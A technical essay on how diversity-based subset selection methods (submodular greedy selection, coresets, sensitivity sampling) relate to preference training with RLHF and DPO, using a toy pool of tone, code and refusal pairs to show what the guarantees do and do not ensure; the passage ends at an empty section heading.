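# What diversity-based data selection guarantees promise for preference training

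## Preference data, training on it, and choosing a subset

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to answer questions in a conversational format. Developers give the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust its parameters to make responses like the better one more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT.

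Public collections of such pairs often contain hundreds of thousands of examples, and developers often want to use fewer. Submodular selection, coresets and determinantal point processes (DPPs) are families of methods that pick a small, varied subset, and all come with mathematical guarantees. These guarantees concern different quantities, such as the score of the subset, the training loss or the variance of a random sample, while developers want to know how the trained model will behave.

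### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The prompt might be an angry email from a customer, the chosen response a courteous reply and the rejected response a curt one. Either a person or another language model judges which response is better.

The "chosen" response is only better than the rejected one, not necessarily good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that both responses to a prompt can be wrong and the pair is still usable if one is less wrong. Annotators often grade their preference on a scale of five or eight points, which developers then reduce to a single bit, discarding how strong the preference was. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, observe that annotators reject a toxic response strongly and may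 reject a slightly clumsy one only weakly, yet both pairs get the same label in training.

The labels are also noisy. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such labels, developers need an assumption about where they come from. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another is

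P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Disagreement between annotators counts as noise around one shared score, although Lambert notes that it can also hide real differences between people.

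The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predictions. Preference labels therefore give information about reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, but no number of labels can determine the absolute level of the reward.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of text. Developers train it by minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

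−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This is logistic regression on reward differences. A simple case is a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the prompt and response and θ holds the weights to learn. The difference in reward is then θ·z with z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), so the fit depends on each pair only through z. If the two responses have almost the same features, z is close to zero and the pair contributes almost nothing to the fit, however unusual its prompt.

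In classical RLHF, the developers next use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, treats the language model as a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It keeps the classical objective: high expected reward, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another) between π and a reference policy π₀. The reference is normally the model as it stood before preference training. For any reward r, the best policy under this objective is

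π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except probabilities the two models can compute:

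L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

averaged over the pairs. The quantity β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the pair's weight, σ(implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺). At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) and a weight of one half. Once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by three, the weight drops to about 0.05, so a pair that repeats what the model has already learned has little effect.

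Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in controlled comparisons. DPO is still widely used because it is simple and lets a team try different data quickly. He judges that the data and the initial model matter far more than the choice among DPO's many variants.

### Why anyone selects

Human preference labels cost much more than labels from AI models. Banerjee and colleagues estimate about $1.30 per human preference pair, dividing a reported crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the number of comparisons it covered. Their synthetic pairs, which one language model wrote and another judged, cost between one and two cents each. Lambert's 2026 figures are a dollar or more for a human judgement, sometimes above ten dollars, and less than a cent for an AI judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair, but the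 work took fewer than 20 trained annotators roughly nine months.

Training is cheap compared with human labelling. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) describes fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on hardware that rents for about $1.75 an hour. That is less than two hundredths of a cent per example. DPO costs more because it processes two responses per pair and needs probabilities from two models, but for a model of that size it still costs far less than human labels. Selecting a subset therefore saves much more money before labelling than after it. The financial case for selecting after labelling is somewhat stronger for very large models, for teams that repeat the same run many times, and when the labels came from an AI model at a cent each.

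The other reason to choose a subset is redundancy. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on increasing amounts of synthetic data and measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the trained model's response to a reference response. On helpfulness, most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars ($400 pays for about 39,000 pairs). After that, the win rate levelled off for two of the models and fell for the third. They suggest that later pairs added little new information because one model had written all the pairs and one judge had labelled them. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the near-duplicates.

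The same experiments show that training on a small dataset can be worse than not training at all. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, had a win rate of 0.41 on summaries before any training. After fine-tuning and DPO on 230 human-labelled pairs, its win rate fell to 0.20, and it took about 6,000 pairs to bring it back to 0.42.

### Choosing what to label, and pruning what has labels

Data selection can mean choosing which unlabeled pairs to send to annotators, or choosing which labeled pairs to train on, which is called data pruning. *Learning From Less Data* (Kaushal, Doctor and colleagues, 2018) made this distinction for image classification, where pruning is meant to reduce computation and active learning, in which the algorithm picks what to label, is meant to reduce human effort.

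Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work on the labelling task. Generating responses is cheap, so they generate many for each prompt and then choose which to compare. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and a hundred such prompts make 2,800, of which the budget may cover a small fraction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also generates responses before choosing pairs, but uses a large language model instead of human annotators. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, work on the pruning task. They keep around a tenth of the pairs in finished datasets, citing training cost and redundant or low-quality examples. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, offer one framework for both tasks, which is elegant but makes them easier to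 confuse.

Selection before labelling has less information to use than selection after it. Before labelling, the selector has only a prompt and two responses. In the linear model above, it knows the vector z only up to its sign, because the winner hasn't been determined. After labelling, it also knows the winner, so it can compute the loss on the pair and the gap in implicit reward. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by this gap, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, as computed by an already aligned model. They keep the pairs with the smallest values. Since they rank by signed value, the pairs at the top of the list are those where the aligned model gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward. These will include annotator mistakes as well as instructive pairs.

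Success at pruning a labelled dataset therefore does not guarantee success at choosing which items to label. If a method uses the labels to find a tenth of the dataset that trains as good a model as the whole, labelling only a tenth from the start might have produced a much worse model. Methods that use only the similarity between items avoid this problem and can be used for either task.

### Representative and spread-out subsets

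In this literature, "diverse" can mean either representative or spread out. A representative subset matches the proportions of the pool, the full set from which it is selected. *On the Interplay of Subset Selection and Informed Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives a workable definition, which divides the pool into clusters and requires each cluster to have about the same share of the subset as of the pool. A spread-out subset has items that are far apart, whatever the proportions of the pool.

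Papers define "representative" differently. Kaushal and colleagues call a subset representative when every item in the pool has a similar item in the subset. This is a weaker requirement than matching the pool's proportions, and "geometric coverage" describes it better. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026), a sample is representative if it contains many of the features that are common across the dataset. That paper separately measures the distance between the subset's distribution and the pool's.

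A small example shows how far the two aims can diverge. Suppose that in a pool of 100 preference pairs, 90 have responses that differ in tone, as with the courteous and the curt email, and 8 have responses that differ in code quality. In the other 2, the prompt is a dangerous request, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one complies. Two pairs have similarity 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Real pairs about tone are not perfect duplicates, but this simplification makes the calculations easy to check.

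If the budget allows ten pairs, exact proportions would be 9, 0.8 and 0.2, so the representative choice is nine pairs about tone, one about code and none about refusal. Ten selected items form 45 possible pairings, and the spread-out choice is the selection with the most pairings between different groups. It has 32, while the representative choice has 9.

| Group | Pool | Representative ten | Spread-out ten |
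|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 90 | 9 | 4 |
| Code | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Random selection is representative on average, but it also tends to miss the smallest group. Ten pairs drawn at random include neither of the two refusal pairs about 81% of the time.

The spread-out choice takes both refusal pairs only because they are unlike the rest, and it would have taken two garbled or mislabelled pairs for the same reason, so spreading out is not necessarily the safer policy. *Learning From Less Data* (2019), a later paper on image data with the same main title as that of Kaushal and colleagues, found that maximizing the smallest distance between selected images worked better than geometric coverage when the data had two classes and many near-identical images. On datasets with many classes and little redundancy, the same criterion tended to pick outliers, and geometric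 coverage worked better.

One compromise, used in *On the Interplay of Subset Selection and Informed Graph Neural Networks*, is to fix each cluster's share first and then pick items that are far apart within the cluster. In the example, this would still leave out the refusal pairs, because the shares are fixed before distance is considered.

### Four steps from a subset to behaviour

A developer who relies on a mathematical guarantee for one of these selections is relying, in the end, on a chain of four claims.

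1. The algorithm finds a set with a high score. The score is a surrogate, a quantity that the algorithm optimizes in place of the one that matters. In the example it could be the number of pairings that cross between groups.
2. A high score means that the subset approximates the pool's loss well. A model's average loss on the ten selected pairs, perhaps after weighting them, would then be close to its average loss on all 100.
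3. A well-approximated loss yields an accurate reward or policy on new data, which here means prompts and responses from outside the pool.
4. That accuracy yields the wanted behaviour in use. When someone asks the finished model for something dangerous, in words that no annotator ever saw, it refuses.

When the pairs have no labels, the subset can only approximate the loss the pool would have if someone labelled all of it. Han and colleagues avoid using this loss. They relate the choice of pairs to how precisely DPO estimates the policy's parameters, and then relate that precision to the gap between the trained policy and the best one under the RLHF objective.

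## Submodular selection: a guarantee about the score of the chosen set

Submodular selection provably satisfies the first claim in the chain, that the algorithm finds a set with a high score. The developer chooses how to score subsets, and an algorithm builds a subset one item at a time. A theorem from 1978 shows that this subset reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. The proof doesn't involve a model, labels or training loss, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends entirely on the score.

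### Diminishing returns

A set function f gives a number to every subset of the pool. It is monotone if adding an item never lowers the number. It is submodular if an added item helps less the more the set already contains. Formally, whenever A is a subset of B and the item j is outside B,

f(A ∪ {j}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {j}) − f(B).

Each side of the inequality is the marginal gain of j, meaning the amount it adds to the score.

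A common submodular score in data selection is facility location, which takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. If s(i, j) is the similarity of items i and j, the score of a subset S is

f(S) = Σᵢ max { s(i, j) : j in S },

where i runs over the whole pool. Every item in the pool contributes its similarity to the nearest selected item, so the score measures geometric coverage. A new item can only raise these maxima, which makes the score monotone. It raises the term for item i by the amount by which s(i, j) exceeds the best similarity so far, or by nothing. In a larger set the best similarity so far is at least as high, so the increase is no bigger, and adding up over the pool preserves this. Some other diversity scores, including the log-determinant scores related to DPPs, are submodular too.

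### The greedy algorithm and its proof

Trying every subset to find the best one is impractical because a pool of 100 pairs has about 17 trillion subsets of ten. The greedy algorithm instead starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the item with the largest marginal gain, never removing any, until it has k items. Because an item's gain never increases as the set grows, its old gain is an upper limit on its current one, and implementations use this to skip most of the recalculation.

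The theorem applies to any monotone submodular score that is zero for the empty set. Let O be the highest-scoring set of k items and Sₜ the greedy set after t steps.

1. Adding the greedy items to O cannot lower its score, so f(O) ≤ f(O ∪ Sₜ).
2. Now start from Sₜ and add the items of O one by one. By submodularity, each gains at most what it would have gained if it had joined Sₜ directly. The difference f(O ∪ Sₜ) − f(Sₜ) is therefore at most the sum of k separate gains.
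3. The greedy algorithm takes the item with the largest gain, so none of those k gains exceeds f(Sₜ₊₁) − f(Sₜ). Putting the steps together, f(O) − f(Sₜ) ≤ k · [f(Sₜ₊₁) − f(Sₜ)].
4. Each greedy step thus closes at least 1/k of the gap that remains between its score and the best one.
5. The gap starts at f(O), because the empty set scores zero. After k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · f(O), and (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is always below 1/e, or about 0.368.

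The greedy set's score is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the best possible score. This fraction is called the approximation ratio. For small budgets, the exact formula in the last step gives a higher guarantee: 75% for two items, 70.4% for three and 65.1% for ten.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general. Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved this for max k-cover, the problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many points as possible. Max k-cover is facility location with similarities of 0 and 1, where the candidates need not be the same objects as the items to cover. No polynomial-time algorithm for it can guarantee a ratio above 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

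Extra computation improves the guarantee only slightly. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, considered algorithms that try every possible starting set of a given size and complete each one greedily. They showed that no algorithm with the same order of computation has a better guarantee. By their formula, trying every possible first item raises the guarantee for choosing ten items from 65% to 69% but multiplies the computation by the size of the pool.

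### The ratio on the 100 pairs

In the pool of 90 tone pairs, 8 code pairs and 2 refusal pairs, similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The facility-location score of a subset is then the number of pairs in the pool whose group has at least one selected member.

With a budget of two pairs, the greedy algorithm first picks a tone pair, which adds 90 points, and then a code pair, which adds 8. A refusal pair would have added 2. The total of 98 is the highest possible score for two pairs, but the selected set contains nothing about refusing dangerous requests for the model to train on.

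With a budget of three, the greedy algorithm picks one pair from each group and gets the best possible score, 100. The guaranteed score is only 63.2, or 70.4 by the exact formula. A single tone pair scores 90, so any three pairs that include one satisfy the guarantee. Three pairs drawn at random include a tone pair 99.9% of the time.

With a budget of ten, the score guides only the first three choices. Once the subset has one pair from each group, every remaining gain is zero, and tie-breaking decides the other seven. The representative ten from the earlier comparison, with nine tone pairs and one code pair, scores 98. The spread-out ten, which includes refusals, scores 100. Leaving out refusals therefore lowers the score by only two points, while the guarantee allows a shortfall of 35.

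The guarantee is weak here partly because one group is so large, but it would not be much stronger with equal groups. If the pool had ten groups of ten pairs and the budget was ten, the greedy algorithm would score 100, and random selection would average 67, still above the guaranteed 65.1. In some pools, random selection does fall short of the guarantee. If 50 of the 100 pairs resembled nothing else and the other 50 formed ten groups of five, the best ten would score 50 and a random ten about 26. The guarantee then rules out scores that random selection would often produce.

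A developer who cares about refusals can change the score. If each refusal pair counts five times, covering that group is worth 10 points instead of 2, and with a budget of two the greedy algorithm picks one tone pair and one refusal pair. The theorem applies equally to both scores. Whether the subset includes refusals depends on the weights, and the developer needs some basis other than the theorem for choosing them.

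### The ratio depends on where zero is

Adding the same constant to every subset's score does not change which subset is best or the order in which the greedy algorithm picks items, but it does change what "63% of the best score" means.

This matters most when the real aim is to make a cost small. Suppose the cost D(S) is the total distance from the items in the pool to their nearest selected item, and the developer turns it into a score by subtracting it from 100. If the best achievable cost is 5, the best score is 95. The guarantee is a score of at least 60, which corresponds to a cost of about 40, or eight times the best. In general, if C is the cost assigned to the empty set, the theorem gives

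D(greedy) ≤ 0.632 · D(best) + 0.368 · C.

More than a third of the starting cost may remain, however small the best cost is. In a pool of 100 items with C = 100, any subset that leaves an average distance below 0.4 satisfies the bound, and a random subset may well do that. If the developer had subtracted the cost from 1,000 instead of 100, a cost of 371 would have satisfied the bound.

Developers often face this choice without noticing it. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for embeddings, runs from −1 to 1, but the proof holds only if no similarity is negative. Adding 1 to each similarity meets that condition, but in a pool of 100 it also adds 100 to the score of every non-empty subset. If the best subset has a total cosine similarity of 80, its shifted score is 180 and the guaranteed score is 114. Subtracting the added 100 leaves 14, about 17% of the best total.

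Coreset methods use quantities of this kind to limit the error in the training loss or its gradient. In these methods, a subset can reach at least 63% of the best score and still have an error many times larger than necessary.

### Scores that are not quite submodular

Some useful scores don't have diminishing returns. One example is gradient matching, which looks for a weighted subset whose average gradient (the direction in which training would move the model) is close to that of the pool. Suppose the pool's gradient is (1, 0), two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (0, −1), and the score is the reduction in squared error. The first example scores 0.5 alone. The second scores 0 alone because its gradient is perpendicular to the pool's. Together their gradients add up to (1, 0), so the pair scores 1. This is more than the sum of their separate scores, which is impossible with a submodular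 score.

*Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) handles such cases with a submodularity ratio. Given a starting set and a group of new items, the ratio is the sum of the gains from adding each new item alone, divided by the gain from adding them all at once. In the gradient example, this is 0.5/1, or 0.5. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) calls a score γ-weakly submodular if the ratio never falls below γ for the sets that matter. For a submodular score, γ is at least 1.

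Only the second step of the proof changes. The sum of the separate gains is now at least γ times the joint gain, so each greedy step closes at least γ/k of the gap rather than 1/k. The approximation ratio becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is the familiar 63.2% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5, and roughly γ for small γ.

The question is then how large γ is for a realistic problem. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *TAGCOS*, give a formula for gradient matching. Their method selects data for instruction tuning, which trains a model on prompts that each come with one desired response. It computes a gradient for every example, sorts the examples into clusters by gradient, and in each cluster runs orthogonal matching pursuit, a relative of the greedy algorithm that adds the most promising example and then refits all the weights. The score is a constant minus the matching error, where the error includes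 a penalty λ on large weights. They show that this score is weakly submodular with

γ = λ / (λ + M·G²).

G is an upper limit on the length of any example's gradient, and M is the target size of the subset. The value of γ therefore falls as the developer selects more examples. With λ = G = 1 and M = 100, γ is 1/101, and a greedy algorithm that always took the largest actual gain would be guaranteed to reach about 1% of the best score. Zhang and colleagues selected about 53,427 examples in 100 clusters, an average of 534 per cluster. The table keeps λ = G = 1 for illustration.

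| Examples selected (M) | γ | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.0% |
| 534 (one average cluster) | 0.0019 | 0.19% |
| 53,427 (no clusters) | 0.000019 | 0.0019% |

Raising λ improves γ, but it also pushes the weights toward zero, which makes the selected gradients match the pool's less well.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem limits how many examples the algorithm needs to bring the error within a chosen tolerance. It does not state the ratio 1 − e^(−γ). The limit is the size of the best set divided by γ, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the starting error to the tolerance. With γ = 1/101 and a tolerance of one hundredth of the starting error, this comes to 465 times the size of the best set. The algorithm stops at M = 100 examples anyway, so with these values the theorem does not lower the number of examples further.

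They use the theorem mainly to argue for clustering. Each cluster has a smaller target than the whole pool, so its γ is larger and the upper limit on the size of its chosen set is smaller. This is true, but a smaller upper limit does not prove that the chosen set is smaller. The formula also predicts their training results poorly. Going from 100 to 200 clusters would raise γ, yet the average over three benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.4. Clustering still seemed to help, since random selection and matching pursuit without clusters both scored 46.8. Training on all of the data, 20 times as much, scored 49.6.

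### What the 63% covers in two recent methods

In *SubZeroCore*, Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) select images for training classifiers without first training a model on the pool. They correctly state that the theorem guarantees about 63% of the maximum of whichever submodular function the user has chosen. Their function is a facility-location score, computed separately within each class, that multiplies the similarity to each selected image by a density weight. The weight depends on the distance from an image to its K-th nearest neighbour. It is near 1 when that distance is close to average, and lower for images in unusually sparse or crowded regions.

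The weight protects against outliers, including many mislabelled images. When Moser and colleagues gave 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a wrong label, their method held up better than plain facility location. But the weight would be a problem for the refusal pairs. If the 100 pairs are treated as one class, with distance equal to 1 minus similarity and K set to 5, every tone or code pair has five identical neighbours at distance 0 and gets a weight of 0.99. Each refusal pair has only one identical neighbour, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is at distance 1, and its weight is less than one ten-billionth. The guarantee still holds in full, but covering the refusal group now adds almost nothing to the score. If the tone pairs were only nearly identical, as real ones would be, even a third or fourth tone pair would add more.

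In an appendix, Moser and colleagues try to extend the guarantee from the score to the trained model. They argue in an informal lemma that a greedy subset, because it reaches 63% of the best score, has a lower Rademacher complexity (a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random labels) than random subsets of the same size, and that the expected loss is lower by some amount Δ ≥ 0. They acknowledge that deriving Δ rigorously would require assumptions about the data and the similarity measure. A more basic problem is that reaching 63% does not distinguish greedy subsets from random ones if random ones reach it too, as they almost always do in the 100-pair example. Experiments could still show an advantage over random selection, but the comparison on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, includes eight other selection methods and not random selection.

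*GRACE* (Tang, Li and Chen, 2026) selects examples for fine-tuning language models and revises the selection during training. Its analysis starts from the difference between the pool's gradient and the subset's, which is closer to what a developer cares about. For a single-layer transformer, the paper gives an upper bound on this difference. The bound depends on how far each example in the pool is from a selected one, how large the loss gradient is at the outputs of the selected examples, and a constant that the choice of subset cannot affect.

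The greedy algorithm then maximizes a different quantity, the weighted sum of a facility-location score based on cosine similarities in the model's last layer and an importance score for each selected example. The bound is lowest when the selected examples have small output gradients, but the importance score favours moderately difficult examples, with the preferred difficulty depending on the budget. Tang and colleagues chose this because very high values may come from noisy or mislabelled data. But the 63% in their theorem applies only to the weighted sum, and they don't show how to derive a bound on the gradient difference from it. The algorithm also selects from a random sample of the pool at each revision, so "the best possible score" means the best within that sample.

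### Greedy selection usually beats its worst case

Greedy selection can be expected to do better than 63% in practice, because that ratio describes the worst score and pool that can be constructed, and real data are rarely so difficult. In the 100-pair example, the greedy algorithm finds the best score at every budget. *Submodular meets Spectral* reports that greedy algorithms work well in practice even on strongly correlated data, and that the submodularity ratio predicted their performance much better than earlier measures did. Gradient matching may also do better than its guarantee suggests, because the formula in TAGCOS gives only a lower limit for γ, and the true value for a particular dataset may be far higher.

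Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, prove a better ratio when the greedy set and the best set overlap. This improves on the 1978 result for subsets of at least half the pool, but data pruning usually keeps much less than half, so the improvement is of little use here.

A developer can get a tighter guarantee than 63% by checking the greedy set after selection. The second step of the proof implies that the best score is at most the greedy score plus the k largest gains still available. In the example with a budget of two, the greedy score is 98 and the two largest remaining gains are 2 each, so the best score is at most 102 and the greedy set reaches at least 96% of it. With a budget of three, no gains remain, so the greedy set is optimal. The check takes one more pass over the pool.

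So the objection is right about how well the algorithm maximizes the score. But even the optimal set of two leaves out the refusal pairs, and an algorithm that maximizes the score well is harder to blame for disappointing training results. Tang and colleagues compared plain facility location with random selection on MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They used a tenth of the full training budget and tested three language models on two sets of problems, one similar to the training data and one not. Facility location was less accurate than random selection in four of the six comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points, equally accurate in one, and more accurate in the other, by 1.9 points. TAGCOS was less accurate than random selection in all six. On summaries of everyday dialogues, facility location did better than random selection in seven of nine comparisons,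 each time by less than a point.

GRACE beat random selection in all six mathematics comparisons. When Tang and colleagues removed its facility-location term, accuracy on two of the models fell by 0.3 to 2.8 points. Removing the importance score, which does not measure diversity, lowered it by 1.1 to 5.7 points.

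## Coresets: a guarantee about the training loss

Researchers build coresets to limit the training loss, which a high facility-location score does not do by itself. A coreset is a subset, usually weighted, whose loss is provably close to that of the whole pool. In practice, the name covers at least three guarantees. A strong coreset keeps the loss close for every setting of the model's parameters. The k-center bound limits the average loss of the one model the developer trains on the subset. A gradient coreset keeps the direction of each training step close to the direction the whole pool would give.

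The guarantee also depends on whether "close" means within a fixed amount or within a percentage. Suppose the loss on each of the 100 pairs lies between 0 and 1. The two refusal pairs make up 2% of the pool, so dropping them moves the average loss by at most 0.02. A guarantee that the average stays within 0.02 therefore allows a subset with no refusals. Now suppose some parameter setting produces a model with a loss of 0 on every tone and code pair and 1 on both refusal pairs. Its average loss is 0.02 on the pool but 0 on any subset without refusals, which is an error of 100%. So a guarantee that the average stays within 10% at every parameter setting rules out those subsets.

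### Strong coresets and sensitivity sampling

Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, define a (1 ± ε)-coreset as a weighted subset S with

|L_S(θ) − L(θ)| ≤ ε · L(θ) for every θ,

where L(θ) is the total loss on the pool and L_S(θ) is the weighted total on the subset. If a developer trains on S until its loss is as low as possible, the pool's loss at the resulting parameters is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest achievable. For ε = 0.1 this factor is 1.22. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which parameters training will reach.

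The weights are essential. If the pairs within each group are identical, one pair from each group with weights 90, 8 and 2 reproduces the pool's loss exactly. *BRIEF* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar toy case, with eight examples in three groups and weights 3, 3 and 2. The spread-out ten also work if each tone pair counts 22.5 times, each code pair twice and each refusal pair once. Without those weights, refusals make up 20% of the average loss instead of 2%. The representative ten can't reproduce the pool's loss with any weights, because they include no refusals.

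The usual way to build a strong coreset is sensitivity sampling. The sensitivity of a pair is the largest share of the pool's total loss that it can account for at any parameter setting:

sᵢ = max over θ of ℓᵢ(θ)/L(θ).

Suppose a model can be right about some groups and wrong about others, with losses still between 0 and 1. When it is wrong only about refusals, each refusal pair accounts for half of the total loss, so its sensitivity is 1/2. A code pair has sensitivity 1/8 and a tone pair 1/90. The algorithm draws pairs with probability proportional to sensitivity and weights each one by the inverse of that probability, which makes the weighted loss correct on average. Each group gets a third of the draws on average, so ten draws miss the refusals less than 2% of the time, compared with 81% for uniform random selection.

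To reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of draws needed is at most a constant times

(S/ε²) · (Δ log S + log(1/δ)).

Here S is the sum of all the sensitivities, and Δ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are. For a linear model, Δ is roughly the number of features. In the example S is 3, so for ε = 0.1 the first factor alone is 300, which is too large to be useful for a pool of 100 pairs. But S would still be 3 for a million pairs in the same proportions. With uniform sampling, the bound has to use a sensitivity of 1/2 for every pair. For the pool of 100, this raises S to 50 and multiplies the number of draws by about 17, not counting the logarithm.

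Computing exact sensitivities is about as hard as solving the training problem. Upper bounds are enough for the theorem, but looser bounds require more draws.

### Logistic regression may need almost the whole pool

Training a linear reward is logistic regression on the feature differences z, so results about logistic regression apply when a developer trains only the linear reward head, the final layer of a reward model. These results also limit what can be guaranteed for the whole network, because a guarantee for every setting of all its parameters includes the settings that differ only in the final layer.

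Munteanu and colleagues prove that logistic regression has no small strong coreset in general. Their proof uses a game in which Alice has a string of n bits and Bob wants to learn one of them, but Alice doesn't know which one.

1. For every 1 in her string, Alice places a point with a positive label on an arc of a circle, at the position that stands for that bit. She sends Bob a coreset of these points.
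2. Bob adds one point with a negative label, just inside the arc at the position he is interested in.
3. If Alice has no point there, a straight line separates Bob's point from all of hers, and the logistic loss can come as close to zero as one likes. If she has one, no line separates them, and the loss is at least log 2.
4. A coreset that is accurate within any finite factor lets Bob distinguish these cases. He could have asked about any position, so the coreset must contain the information in the whole string.

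Encoding that string takes on the order of n bits, and encoding each point takes on the order of log n bits. The coreset therefore needs at least n/log n points, up to a constant, even if it can include points from outside the pool. Data pruning can only keep pairs from the pool, and Munteanu and colleagues cite a proof by Tolochinsky and Feldman that, under this restriction, some pools have no coreset smaller than the full pool. Switching to an additive error doesn't help, because the loss is unbounded when the parameters are unbounded.

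This construction is possible with preference pairs. Three features are enough, two for the coordinates and one constant. Real pools are surely less extreme, but the proof shows that guaranteeing a small strong coreset requires some assumption about the data.

### The condition on the data

The assumption that Munteanu and colleagues propose is a limit on a quantity μ. In the notation of preference pairs, it is

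μ = max over θ ≠ 0 of (total of |θ·z| over pairs that θ ranks wrongly) / (total of |θ·z| over pairs that θ ranks correctly).

Reversing θ swaps the two totals, so μ is infinite if some θ ranks every pair correctly. μ is close to 1 if the two totals are about equal for every θ. A small coreset is therefore guaranteed only when the labels conflict.

This condition can fail because a rare group is labelled correctly. Suppose the reward has one feature for each group, and the annotators reversed the labels of 18 tone pairs and 2 code pairs but labelled both refusal pairs correctly. A θ that gives weight only to the refusal feature ranks both refusal pairs correctly and is neutral about the rest, so μ is infinite. If the annotators had reversed one of the two refusal labels, μ would be 4 and the theorem would apply, but only because the model could no longer learn to refuse from the pool. With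 both refusal labels correct, five weighted pairs still reproduce the loss exactly, so an infinite μ does not prove that a small coreset is impossible.

*The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (Dexter, Drineas and Khanna, 2024) reports that the best known size for such a coreset is about dμ/ε² points, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 features, μ = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 400,000 pairs, more than many preference datasets contain. The paper also proves that some datasets with a small μ require about d/ε² points, which would be 100,000 here.

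Munteanu and colleagues estimated μ at 1.9 for a dataset of forest types, 4.4 for web spam and 35 for network intrusions. These figures are rough, since Dexter and colleagues found that the estimation method can be very inaccurate. Dexter and colleagues also show how to calculate μ exactly with a linear program, which a developer with a linear reward head could run on labelled pairs. But they found the calculation too large for about 100,000 data points, so they used a sample of 16,384.

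With the 2018 method, a developer can compute the sampling probabilities before anyone has labelled the pairs, which is useful for preference data. The probabilities depend on how unusual each vector z is within the pool, and reversing the sign of z does not change them. The labels matter only through μ, which determines how many draws are enough. With one feature per group, the method would give refusals about 10% of the draws, which is five times their share of the pool but less than the third they get from exact sensitivities.

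### Regularization and uniform sampling

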